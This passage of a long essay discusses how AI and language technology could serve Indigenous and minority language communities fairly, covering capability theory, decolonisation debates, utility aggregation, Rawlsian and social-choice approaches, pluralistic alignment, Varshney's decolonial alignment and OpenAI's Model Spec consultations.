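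Although people have used human rights as an excuse for war, self-determination is hard to see as a Western imposition, because Western governments resisted it for so long. Former colonies pressed for its inclusion in the human rights treaties of 1966, over the opposition of colonial powers. Indigenous representatives helped to draft the Declaration that Bird quotes. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States were the only states to vote against it when the UN General Assembly adopted it in 2007, though all four later endorsed it.

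Rights help a builder identify what to avoid, but they are much less help in choosing between two harmless tools. Sen's theory of capabilities offers more guidance. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he argues that the success of a society depends on what its people are able to do and be, which income and reported happiness can misrepresent. He often contrasts a person who fasts with one who starves, since both eat equally little but only the person fasting has the option to eat.

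One patient might speak English to a nurse because she likes to, and another because nobody at the clinic understands her language. Records of language use would be the same for both patients, but only the first has the capability to use her own language there.

Bird doesn't reject every universal end. He takes one from Sen, that technology should help people to lead lives they have reason to value, and he can accept it because it is so open. Sen declined to draw up a fixed list of capabilities and left the matter to public discussion. Where a tradition stands in the way of escaping poverty, he wanted the people concerned to decide what to give up. This openness is also a weakness, because somebody still has to judge what people have "reason" to value, and a company could describe almost any app as an expansion of capability.

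The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum does give a list. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she names ten capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and control over one's environment, and argues that every government should secure a minimum of each for every citizen. She takes up three versions of the charge of Western imposition:

- **The list is foreign to other cultures.** Nussbaum replies that every culture contains arguments about its own values. Indian women, for instance, did not need foreigners to tell them to object to violence or unequal inheritance.
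- **The list threatens diversity.** Some people compare cultures to languages and say that the world is poorer for losing any of them. Nussbaum answers that languages don't harm people, while customs often do. One can want to save Breton or Cornish without wanting to save domestic violence.
- **The list is paternalistic.** Her answer is that governments should secure opportunities and leave people free not to use them. Someone with plenty of food may still fast.

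These are good replies, and the list is less intrusive than it looks. It includes literacy, for example, but this need not favour written languages over oral ones. A person can be literate in a contact language while her vernacular stays unwritten, so the list does not require anyone to devise a spelling for Kunwinjku.

Dunford's deeper objection is that theories of this kind treat individual persons as the only things that matter in themselves, so a community or a river counts only through its effects on individuals. Many Quechua and Aymara people would disagree, and he thinks it is colonial to settle the question before hearing from them. This is a serious objection to the theory's foundation but a weaker one to the list, because someone who holds that the land matters in itself can also want every child to be healthy. Nussbaum hoped that people would support the same list for different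 reasons.

### Wiredu and Táíwò on borrowed ideas

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu wanted to decolonise African thought and also defended universals. In *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), he argued that cultural universals must exist, since people from different cultures can communicate and could not do so if their cultures had nothing in common. He traced these universals to humans' shared biology and shared ability to reason and use language. He also proposed a universal moral principle, "sympathetic impartiality", which requires people to give the interests of others the kind of concern they would want for their own. A company violates this principle if it guards its own training data while taking a people's recordings without permission.

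The argument from communication is convincing against the idea that cultures are sealed off from each other, but it shows only that people can understand one another's goals. Two communities can understand each other perfectly and still want different things.

Wiredu also knew how easily a local idea can pass for a universal one. *Decolonise Philosophy* (2017), an essay on a philosophy blog, reports his argument that the creation of the world out of nothing, a staple of Western debates about God, is almost unintelligible in Akan, his native language. His remedy was to think such ideas through in an African language and see whether they held up. Zeyad el Nabolsy, whom Thomas Meagher quotes in *For Modernity* (Blog of the APA, 2023), explains that Wiredu considered decolonisation successful once people had examined an inherited idea critically, even if they then kept it. Te Hiku did much the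 same with speech recognition. Its experts examined the standard Māori test and rejected it, but the team kept word error rate as a measure.

In *Against Decolonisation*, the Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2022) says he thinks that the word "decolonisation" now does more harm than good. He supports decolonisation in its original sense of a colony becoming self-governing, but attacks the later demand that former colonies give up everything with "even the slightest whiff of the colonial past". He thinks this demand insults the people it should help, because it assumes that Africans could never have adopted a foreign idea for good reasons of their own. He asks, for example, what anyone would gain by decolonising jùjú, a style of Nigerian popular music with Yorùbá roots that relies on instruments such as electric guitars and accordions.

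He agrees with the critics about the linguistic damage. When he was at school in Ìbàdàn, pupils from Cotonou, in what is now Benin, came to stay. The hosts practised their French and the visitors their English all week, and they discovered only on the last evening that most of them were Yorùbá. He writes that growing up with one language at school and another at home has left many African scholars believing their own languages are unfit for serious thought.

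Táíwò objects to treating a person's choice of language as evidence of a colonised mind. The Kenyan novelist Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o had argued that African writers should publish in African languages. His own school punished pupils who spoke Gĩkũyũ with canings, fines and signs that read "I am stupid", according to The Point's *Theories of Justice*. Táíwò points out that D. O. Fágúnwà wrote in Yorùbá while he worked for the colonial authorities, and that Wole Soyinka chose English at the time of independence. Neither choice fits the idea that writing in the coloniser's language is a sign of a colonised mind.

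According to *Decolonization and its discontents* (Marshall, 2022), he also considers the decolonisation of language an oversold promise. His evidence includes official plans to use African languages in Niger, Mali, Cameroon, Senegal and Nigeria, which ran into difficulties with multilingualism, education and illiteracy. Speech technology might now ease the problem of illiteracy, but a government would still have to choose which of its country's languages to use.

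Reviewers have mostly replied that Táíwò defines his target too narrowly. Nyamnjoh (2024), in the review essay *Against Decolonization*, argues that Ngũgĩ and Wiredu, the two thinkers Táíwò discusses at length, never asked Africans to shut out foreign ideas. The real targets, the historian Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni and the Latin American school, appear mainly in the footnotes. Hull (2023), in *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*, adds that the strict definition excludes even Wiredu's programme. Meagher suggests defining decolonisation as removing whatever still serves a colonial function while keeping what merely dates from colonial times. Marshall asks how Africans could pursue political self-determination without knowledge shaped by their own experience.

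These replies rebut Táíwò's proposal to drop the word, but not his main point that a thing's colonial origin is not a sufficient reason to reject it. Nyamnjoh agrees that some writers treat it as sufficient. In language technology, Bird and Te Hiku do not, since Te Hiku built its recogniser with American software and Bird used a recorder in Kabulwarnamyo. Táíwò's objection applies more strongly when the critique treats a community's enthusiasm for a Western tool as a sign of colonial influence.

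### Giving each community what it prefers

Builders could try to avoid these arguments by not asking what is good for people at all. They would find out what each community prefers and satisfy those preferences as far as possible. The objective would be to choose the option *x* that makes this sum as large as possible:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, u_i(x)$$

Here *u*ᵢ is the utility function of community *i*, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The sum gives the whole world a single objective without imposing a goal on any community. The economist John Harsanyi gave this kind of sum a strong defence in 1955. He proved that if individuals and society both choose rationally under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must be maximising a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not provide the weights.

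Choosing the weights raises the same problem that maximin had with separate reward models, because the communities' scores have no common scale. Economists can infer a utility function from the gambles someone would accept. But if they doubled every number in one community's function, it would fit the community's choices just as well, and the community would count twice as much in the sum.

An obvious remedy is to score each community's worst option 0 and its best option 1. Suppose a coastal community prefers a translator and an inland community prefers a tool for searching its archive. If these are the only options, each option scores 1 in total and the result is a tie. Then somebody adds a third option, releasing all recordings to the public. The coastal community has mild feelings about this, but the inland community is horrified because its archive includes ceremonies. The inland community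 would be indifferent between having the translator for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of archive search and a 1/11 chance of public release. Its score for the translator is therefore 10/11, or about 0.91.

| Option | Coastal community | Inland community | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 1 | 0.91 | **1.91** |
| Archive search | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| Public release | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** |

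The translator now wins easily, although neither community has changed its view of either tool. The inland community's wish for archive search counts for almost nothing on the scale because the community also faces a possible loss that it considers terrible. A rule that looks neutral has therefore penalised the community for caring about its ceremonies.

People compare needs across communities, often sensibly. Most would agree that being unable to describe a pain to a doctor is worse than having no spellchecker. They judge this by considering what matters in any human life, not by measuring how strongly anyone feels. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon made this point in *Preference and Urgency* (1975). A man may be willing to go hungry to build a monument to his god, but his claim to help with the monument is still weaker than his claim to help with food would be. If that is right, builders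 who want to add up preferences fairly need a shared idea of which needs are urgent, so they cannot avoid universal ends.

### Preferences that have adapted to circumstances

The proposal also takes people's existing preferences as given, including those they have adapted to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster discussed such preferences through the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a village in Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable clean water and apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to see it differently.

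A developer who maximised satisfied preferences would find it easy to satisfy a community that has stopped hoping for anything. The developer could also raise the total by advertising, which changes what people want without giving them more of what they wanted before.

Correcting people's preferences for them is also dangerous. The officials who ran Australia's mission schools also thought they knew what Aboriginal families would want if those families understood their own interests. A company can abuse the idea of adaptive preferences to dismiss a community's refusal, just as easily as a critic can abuse it to dismiss a community's enthusiasm.

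In "What, After All, Is Decolonisation?", the first chapter of his 2022 book, Táíwò asks whether past coercion, inertia or people's own choice sustains a colonial practice that outlives colonial rule, and he wants evidence before anyone rules out choice. The same questions apply when a community refuses an outside offer. The best evidence comes from improving people's options and seeing whether they change their minds. Te Hiku has a speech recogniser that works well and still refuses to sell its recordings to outside developers, so its refusal can't be resignation. The Beilel community in Indonesia, which declined help to revive its language, is harder to judge, because nobody can now show its members what earlier help would have achieved. Without such evidence, it is safer to take people at their word, because an offer can be repeated, but wrongly overriding a refusal may do damage that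 is hard to undo.

### What a community will not sell

In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of more than 100 million dollars to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the government had taken in the 1870s. The Sioux refused the money because they wanted the land, and the fund has since grown with interest to more than a billion dollars. Mager and colleagues found that some of the Indigenous participants they questioned similarly wanted to keep ceremonies and sacred songs out of any translation system. Bird warns that technologists who treat Indigenous knowledge as a commodity risk disenfranchising the people who have authority over it.

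A sum of utilities cannot represent such a refusal well. Suppose the release of a sacred song would cause a thousand people to lose 1,000 units of utility each, for a total loss of a million. If 200 million outsiders each gained a hundredth of a unit from a slightly better chatbot, the total gain would be two million, so releasing the song would increase the sum. Assigning a larger loss to each person would not solve the problem, because a large enough number of outsiders could still outweigh it.

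Making the loss infinite also fails, because even a tiny risk of a leak would then outweigh every possible benefit. The community could not justify keeping a recording of the song even in its own locked archive. People who hold a song sacred don't generally reason like this, and may well record it and take reasonable care of the recording.

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that someone who would give up a friend for a large enough sum has misunderstood friendship, because refusing to put a price on it is part of being a friend. On this view, a refusal to sell sacred knowledge is better treated as a limit on what builders may do than as a very high price. Builders can still maximise preference satisfaction, but only among options that use each people's knowledge with its permission.

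Scanlon's example of the monument helps show how far this limit reaches. The builder has a strong claim that other people should not knock the monument down, but only a weak claim to their money. In the same way, a people that holds its songs sacred can require a company to leave them out of its training data, but it cannot require the company to pay for an archive, nor can it forbid its neighbours to build a translator from recordings of their own.

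## How could a system's values be chosen fairly among communities that disagree?

Builders who leave out everything a people has refused to share still have to decide whose values a system will follow in the rest of its work. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that they should not begin by looking for the true moral theory. He thinks each of the main Western theories either has implications few people can accept or leaves too much undecided. Even someone who found the true theory could not convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagree, which he warns could lead to "forms of domination".

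Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles for AI, using an idea from the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked how citizens with different religions and moral beliefs could share a state. He answered that they need to agree only on principles for that one purpose, and can support them for different reasons. Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles for AI. Builders could use what people already agree on, ask what people would choose if nobody could favour themselves, or combine people's views by adding them up or voting.

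This approach starts from the belief that people are free and equal, so it is not neutral. Someone who thinks that one religion's law binds everybody would reject it. Decolonial critics would struggle to justify rejecting it, because they too rely on the equality of persons and peoples.

### Three communities and three systems

Suppose communities A, B and C make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the people a chatbot will serve, and its developer can afford only one of three versions. The table shows how good each version is for each community, on a scale from 0 to 1 that all three communities accept.

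| System | A (80%) | B (15%) | C (5%) | Average weighted by population | Average with communities equal | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | **0.77** | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | **0.55** |
| Z | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.53 | **0.65** | 0.5 |

The developer would choose X if every person counted equally, Z if every community counted equally, and Y under either maximin or a weighting halfway between people and communities (τ = 0.5 in the formula of Blasi and colleagues). Each version is best for some community, so any choice will disappoint somebody.

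Giving each community its own version would avoid the conflict, but communities would still have to share some things, such as the text the underlying model learns from or the list of requests it refuses from everyone.

### Principles that people already share

Gabriel first considers letting each society's own idea of justice govern the AI that people use there. He finds this attractive but sees three limits. Some societies widely support practices that harm people, groups with decent but different values still come into conflict, and a global technology may be hard to divide by country. Small peoples face a further problem. In practice, "society" usually means a state, so Australian ideas of justice would govern a chatbot in Kabulwarnamyo.

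He therefore looks for principles with worldwide support and thinks human rights are good candidates, since people in many traditions endorse them for their own reasons. But he notes that rights against violence and interference, though widely supported, do not determine which goals a developer should put first. Rights to goods such as health care would give more guidance but have much less support in practice. Human rights also developed as duties that states owe to individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot.

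In the example, human rights would rule out X if C's score of 0.1 meant its members got dangerous medical advice. Human rights would not help the developer choose between Y and Z.

Published codes of AI ethics might show wider agreement. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 documents by Anna Jobin and colleagues, who found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. However, companies had written the largest share of the codes, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that such principles are legitimate only if people's right to speak about these matters and influence them comes first.

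Communities can also agree on a word but disagree about what it means. All three could sign a code that requires fairness, even if A thought that meant giving each person equal weight and C thought it meant giving each community equal weight, regardless of its size.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know their place in society or their own moral beliefs, so they cannot choose principles that favour themselves. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and would rule out uses that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he suggests they would want humans to keep some control. Since any of them might turn out to be poor, they might also demand that AI do the most for the world's worst-off people.

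In the example, a woman behind the veil has to choose X, Y or Z without knowing which community is hers. If she assumes, as Harsanyi did, that she is equally likely to be any person, she has an 80% chance of belonging to A, and X gives her the best expected score. Rawls thought she would have no basis for such odds and should protect herself against the worst outcome, which leads to Y. When Rawls wrote about international justice, he put representatives of peoples behind the veil. If each representative were equally likely to speak for A, B or C and wanted the best expected score, they would choose Z.

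The veil therefore supports any of the three systems, depending on who is behind it and how they treat risk. But it does prevent a member of A from defending X by saying that it suits her.

Decolonial critics could object that a person without beliefs or a place in society is another version of the "zero-point". Many people in Arnhem Land connect their language with ancestors and land, and a chooser who knows nothing of her own attachments might give these too little weight. The objection is unfair to Rawls in one respect, because people behind the veil know that some of them will have such attachments and can choose principles that protect them. But someone has to imagine how much the attachments matter, and in a technology company that person will probably be an engineer or a philosopher who doesn't share them.

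### The language that a model serves worst

Choudhury and Deshpande, researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in India, apply Rawls's ideas to languages in *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (2021). Researchers often have to choose between two multilingual models that are each better in different languages. Choudhury and Deshpande found that researchers usually picked the model with the higher average performance, without explaining why this was fair. The problem keeps arising partly because a model of a given size can learn only so much, and adding languages beyond a certain number lowers its average performance.

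They argue that maximin follows from conditions that a fair choice should meet:

- If one model is at least as good as another in every language, choose it.
- If two models differ in only two languages, choose the one with the smaller gap, provided that it does better in the weaker language and leaves it the weaker of the two.
- Treat all languages alike.
- Do not change the choice if somebody regrades all the scores in a way that keeps them in the same order.

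Choosing by average can break the rule about regrading. Suppose stricter marking turned every 0.9 in the example into 0.75 and left the other scores unchanged. With communities weighted equally, Z's average would drop from 0.65 to 0.60, and Y would win with 0.62. Maximin would choose Y under either marking scheme.

The condition about gaps is much more demanding than it looks, because it requires a developer to raise one language from 0.10 to 0.11 even if another falls from 0.90 to 0.12. Anyone who finds this absurd has a good reason to reject the derivation.

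Choudhury and Deshpande also offer a defence of maximin for people who prefer averages. Suppose a developer wants the best weighted average but does not know the right weights, and prepares for the least favourable ones. The best choice is then the same as under maximin:

$$\max_{a}\,\min_{w}\,\sum_j w_j\,a_j \;=\; \min_{w}\,\max_{a}\,\sum_j w_j\,a_j$$

Here *a*ⱼ is a model's score in language *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that language, with all weights adding up to 1. The result assumes that the developer can mix models, for example by using each for part of the time.

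In the example, the best mixture uses Y seven-eighths of the time and Z the rest, which gives B and C about 0.594 each and A 0.675. The least favourable weights are 0 for A, 7/8 for B and 1/8 for C. Maximin therefore gives no weight to A, which has 80% of the people, as long as A is better off than B and C.

Choudhury and Deshpande reanalysed results that show where the rule works well and where it works badly. On a test of labelling parts of speech, the model XLM-R averaged 72.6 and the model MMTE averaged 72.3. In their weakest languages, XLM-R scored 15.9 and MMTE 43.1. Most people would accept a 0.3-point lower average to raise the lowest score by 27.2 points.

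On a test of finding names in text, MMTE again had the higher minimum score, 3.9 against 1.3, but a lower average, 58.3 against 65.4. Both models were useless in their weakest language, so choosing by maximin would lower the average by about seven points with no practical benefit. Choudhury and Deshpande advise researchers to examine such outliers before applying any rule. Both models are now obsolete, but developers still face similar choices.

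The rule protects languages, which is not the same as protecting their speakers. Choudhury and Deshpande treat each language as having its own claim because the usual tests measure performance on technical tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. They acknowledge that a predictive keyboard might help speakers of some languages far more than speakers of others.

### What voting can settle

The third approach Gabriel considers comes from social choice theory, which studies how groups can combine individual views into a joint decision. If everyone in the example votes for their community's favourite, X wins with 80% of the vote. If each community has one vote, Y wins, because B and C prefer it to X, while A and B prefer it to Z. Z has the highest average when the communities count equally, but votes do not measure how much better Z is for C.

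Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose C still likes Z best but now ranks X above Y. Then X beats Y with the votes of A and C, Y beats Z with those of A and B, and Z beats X with those of B and C. Whichever system the developer picks, two of the three communities would prefer the same alternative. The French philosopher Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for the group, and asked for four things:

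- The rule should work whatever rankings people have.
- If everybody ranks one option above another, the group should too.
- The group's order for two options should depend only on how people order those two.
- Nobody should be a dictator whose preferences always decide.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions. Gabriel concludes that social choice cannot settle whose views count or how to measure them.

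The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not rule out a fair choice. It does not apply to averages and maximin, which also use scores that people can compare between communities. To get such scores, a developer must first solve the problem of a common scale.

Arrow's theorem also concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, and real disagreements may be easier to resolve. In the original example, no community ranks Y last, so Y is a natural compromise, and majority voting by community selects it. But any rule based on rankings will break one of the theorem's conditions in some cases. For instance, the Borda count in a pooled reward model breaks the condition about pairs, because adding answers that nobody ranked first changed the winner.

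Gabriel sees more promise in letting people discuss and vote on an AI system's basic principles than in constantly adding up their preferences. Voting can give principles a legitimacy that a philosopher's argument cannot, because people have endorsed them. But someone must first decide who votes, and Gabriel asks whether it should be individuals or states. In the example, a vote on that question would need its own voting rule. If every person had a vote at that stage, A could make one vote per person the rule and then choose X.

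### One chatbot with several views

A chatbot does not have to give everyone the same answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for one model to reflect people's disagreements.

A chatbot can present the whole range of reasonable answers, an approach called Overton pluralism after the political term for the range of acceptable opinion. An answer is reasonable if there is some evidence for it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. If a user asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, the chatbot would describe the case for doing so and the case for keeping the parent with the family.

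This suits a small community only if its view gets into the range. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people and requiring a minimum level of support. A 10% threshold would exclude a view that only C holds. In a worldwide poll, a threshold low enough to include the 2,000 speakers of Kunwinjku would also admit a great many fringe opinions. To avoid giving weak views too much prominence, they suggest that the chatbot could also state how much support each answer has. Members of C would then read every time that hardly anyone agrees with them.

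Developers can also let people steer a model towards a chosen view, such as that of a religion or culture. Members of C could then ask for answers that reflect their own values, however small C is. Ziems and colleagues report that some methods can adapt a model to a group using very little information about the group's preferences.

When the model has little training data about a people, it may produce a stereotype that users mistake for that people's actual views. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can oversimplify complex views. They add that someone has to decide which views to allow, since few people would want a model that users could steer towards hate speech.

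A model can match the spread of opinion in a population by giving each answer as often as people there would. In the example, the chatbot would give C's preferred answer 5% of the time, even to members of C. If the population were the whole world, an answer that only Kunwinjku speakers favoured would appear about once in four million replies. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this method mainly for simulating a population, for instance to test a survey. They ask who the target population of a general chatbot should be but have no answer.

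Other researchers have tried giving communities their own models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which connects a general model to several that represent particular communities. Another model then merges their answers into a summary. C could build its own model and help decide what it contained, but whoever trained the summarising model would influence how much of C's answer stayed in the summary. The 2026 paper's method instead trains one small model to produce the range of views by itself, which is simpler but gives C no component to control.

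### Local values in an open model

In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023), a researcher at IBM, objects to developers choosing moral values for everyone. He calls this moral absolutism, meaning that a company treats its own ethics, usually Western, as correct everywhere and excludes other ideas of right and wrong. He considers this a form of coloniality, because colonial rule also replaced people's moral traditions, and he quotes Gabriel's warning about domination in support. He also asks who gets the help and who decides what is harmful when companies aim for "helpfulness" and "harmlessness", which sound beyond dispute.

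He takes his alternative from Hindu thought, in which *dharma* means right conduct. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* is what is good for everyone, such as telling the truth and not harming living beings. *Viśeṣa-dharma* is what is right for a particular person in a particular situation. For example, a soldier can believe in doing no harm and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor who values truth may lie to a patient to prevent a shock.

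These examples are a good argument against rigid rules but a weaker one against universal ethics, because many universal theories also make right conduct depend on circumstances. A utilitarian anywhere in the world would tell the doctor to lie if that had the best results.

Varshney asks developers for three kinds of openness. They should open their models so that others can alter them. They should open the process of choosing values to society, so that the values come from the communities that will use a system. They should also open that process to forms of knowledge that Western institutions have excluded, because many peoples teach morality through stories, painting or dance rather than written commands. He adds that the methods must be cheap enough for communities to use.

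One existing project goes part of the way. Jacaranda Health, which works in East Africa, trained Meta's open model Llama 2 on 322 million tokens of Swahili and taught it to answer questions about health and farming. Varshney proposes a more ambitious design with four parts:

1. An open language model provides the basic skills.
2. Communities supply their values in whatever form they use, and engineers turn these into modules, which are small sets of adjustments to the model. Making a module costs far less than retraining the whole model.
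3. A public library stores the modules so that anyone can reuse or revise them.
4. A program called an orchestrator examines each request and its social setting, then applies one or more modules.

The design would let a chatbot follow different values for different communities without a separate model for each, but Varshney acknowledges that researchers do not yet know how to reliably extract values from a story or a dance. The public library could also conflict with a people's control over its own knowledge, because Varshney writes that the modules must be open, and Te Hiku Media's objection to open access would apply to them too.

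Someone also has to set limits on the modules. Varshney discusses the objection that Hindu society has oppressed Dalits, the groups below the traditional castes. Suppose a village's leading families supplied a module that advised Dalit users to accept their place. The common duty not to harm others seems to forbid this, but the families might deny that the module was harmful. If the families have the last word, the module stays. Giving the last word to the engineers who run the orchestrator would leave them with much the same power that Varshney wants to take away from today's developers. Letting each user choose a module would protect a Dalit woman from her neighbours' choice, but not from a choice made by her school or employer.

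Varshney does not say who should decide. He treats the worry that models with few controls are dangerous as paternalistic, and cites an argument that open models add negligible risk. That argument was about the models of 2023, which could do far less damage than today's, and it does not address the risk that people in a community will use a module against each other.

### Standards for a system's role

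In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that the people affected should negotiate the limits on a system's behavior. They observe that the raters who help train a chatbot mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard, such as being truthful or harmless, and seldom report what they personally want. They conclude that developers should choose a standard that suits the system's role, aim at it directly, and treat the raters' pooled choices only as evidence about it. A self-driving car, for example, should obey the rules of the road, while an assistant should respect the values of the person it helps, leave hard choices to that person, and refuse to harm others.

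Communities can agree on such standards without agreeing about much else, and without a common scale for everything each of them values. A, B and C could agree that a medical translator must keep patients' words private and add no opinions of its own, even if they never rank all possible answers in the same order.

Different questions can also have different decision rules. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto over the use of their work, and that the people most at risk from a kind of harmful content might have more say in judging it. By the same reasoning, C could have a veto over the use of its own recordings but not over a spelling checker for A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would also let each group run its own system where that system has little effect on outsiders.

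However, communities expect different things of the same role. Teachers in Hawai'i wanted to know who had taught the person interpreting a proverb, but few schools elsewhere would demand that information from a reference book. Communities would therefore have to negotiate what a good teacher or translator does before they could set a standard for either role.

Unequal bargaining power is a more serious difficulty. A company loses almost nothing by abandoning talks with 2,000 speakers, but the speakers may have no other way to get a tool they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a fair agreement needs fair starting conditions, and they call for new institutions to create them. Where no agreement exists, they would let developers use norms that people *would* agree to. This saves time, but a developer can end up imagining C's consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a single system built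 to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would probably lead to "a tyranny of creator values", and imagined consent carries a milder form of the same risk.

### Whose values OpenAI's models serve

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the document's "chain of command", which ranks the company's own rules first, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then instructions from users.

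OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes a small set of hard rules from a larger set of defaults. The hard rules are mostly prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make bombs, and nobody outside the company can override them. Developers and users can change the defaults, such as tone and point of view. The company says it aims to empower developers and users, prevent serious harm, and keep its licence to operate.

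OpenAI does not want its models to act on their own view of what benefits humanity. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey on that basis, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The models are instead meant to serve the values of whoever uses them or builds on them, within limits that OpenAI sets. This approach differs from the absolutism that Varshney describes.

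A community can benefit from OpenAI's chain of command by building its own product and writing the developer's instructions, but the chain has no level for a community as such. If an outsider asks for an imitation of a sacred song, the outsider is the user and the people the song belongs to are a third party. Their protection depends on whether OpenAI's rules treat the imitation as a harm to them.

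Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve them. The company also sought the public's views for *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries considered requests for which people might prefer different answers. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained the rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

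LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI changed its guidelines on political content as a result of its survey of public views. OpenAI deferred some other proposals and rejected others on principle or because they were impractical. In its internal review, it considered risks that rankings of single answers could not reveal, such as mass political manipulation. This is a sensible reason not to follow a survey automatically, but it also means that OpenAI decided which public views would influence its guidelines.

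The 80% figure is weak evidence that the Model Spec suits small communities, because participants had to be able to read English and about a third lived in the United States. The average could also hide a minority who mostly disagreed. If 95% of participants agreed with the ranking model 83% of the time and the other 5% agreed only 20% of the time, the average would still be about 80%. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone and suggests it might one day offer several.

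### Does a fair procedure leave the developer in charge?

OpenAI chose the participants and the requests, interpreted the replies, and decided what to change. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also states that proposals that would apply higher in the chain of command are less likely to succeed, so the public had the least influence over the rules that bind everyone. OpenAI doubts that a process with so many automated parts is legitimate enough.

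A decolonial critic can therefore reply that a company may consult widely and choose fairly, yet still hold all the power to decide. Varshney similarly called the customisation of chatbots that OpenAI offers its users "superficial", because users could not undo the moral training underneath. The same objection applies if the developer in the example studies Rawls, consults all three communities and picks Y. B and C get a much better system than X, but only because the developer chose that rule, and the developer could switch to X next year.

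This reply is right about authority, but fair procedures still have value. A member of C is far better off with 0.55 than with 0.1, whoever made the decision. Handing every decision to communities would not work either, because a rule against helping to make bombs protects people everywhere, and no single community should be able to cancel it.

A process for choosing values can be tested by what happens when a community and a developer disagree. Te Hiku could refuse to license its recordings, and the companies that wanted them had to go without, while the participants in OpenAI's survey could only hope that the company would act on their answers. A developer could keep control of the hard rules and still give communities more power than the survey did, by granting each people a binding veto over the use of its recordings and sacred material. To use such a veto, C would need someone with the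 authority to refuse on behalf of all its members.

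## Who may speak for a language community?

If builders replace one universal objective with a separate objective for each community, the members of each community still have to agree on theirs. The community in the earlier example preferred System Y to System X because it gave archive search a weight of 0.9 and translation a weight of 0.1. Every member may have held those weights, or they may be the average of nine-tenths who care only about the archive and one-tenth who care only about translation. In the second case, System Y gives the one-tenth a score of 0.5, when System X would have given them 0.9. They get the worse system because of their neighbours' preferences instead of a distant company's, and a developer who receives only the community's average cannot tell that they disagreed.

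Bird warns that outsiders can unintentionally serve a clan or gatekeeper, and adds that decisions about how to write a language are particularly sensitive. He consulted Indigenous advisers about many of the topics in his paper, but writes, "I do not speak for them."

### Elders, younger members and an app

Since the 1990s, political philosophers have argued about a similar problem, namely what happens to the least powerful members of a minority group if a state gives the group special rights.

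A hypothetical language community has 1,000 members and 200 hours of recordings, most of them forty years old. Three hundred members live in the home settlement and 700 in distant cities. A company offers to turn the recordings into a free learning app that anyone can download. The elders want to keep the recordings closed because they include family histories and some ceremonies. Younger members in the cities rarely meet a fluent speaker, and many want the app.

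The community could vote, but its members would first have to agree on who has a vote. Suppose 80% of the 300 people in the settlement want the recordings closed and 70% of the 700 in the cities want the app. The recordings would be closed by 240 votes to 60 if only residents of the settlement voted, but the app would win by 550 to 450 if everyone did.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, a leading liberal defender of group rights, argued in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice* (1998) that individual human rights do not protect national minorities from every injustice, and gave language policy as an example. A state can respect everybody's freedom of speech and still run every school and court in the majority's language. *Politics in the Vernacular* (Kymlicka, 2001) describes minority rights as a defence against states that encourage or force everyone to use common institutions in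 a common language.

He supports rules that protect a group from outsiders but opposes rules that restrict its members' basic liberties. In *Culture Constrains*, Halley summarises his view that protecting a group from outsiders need not threaten its members' freedom, but she thinks the problem with cultural rights is more fundamental. The example gives her some support, since closing the recordings excludes both the company and the elders' own grandchildren.

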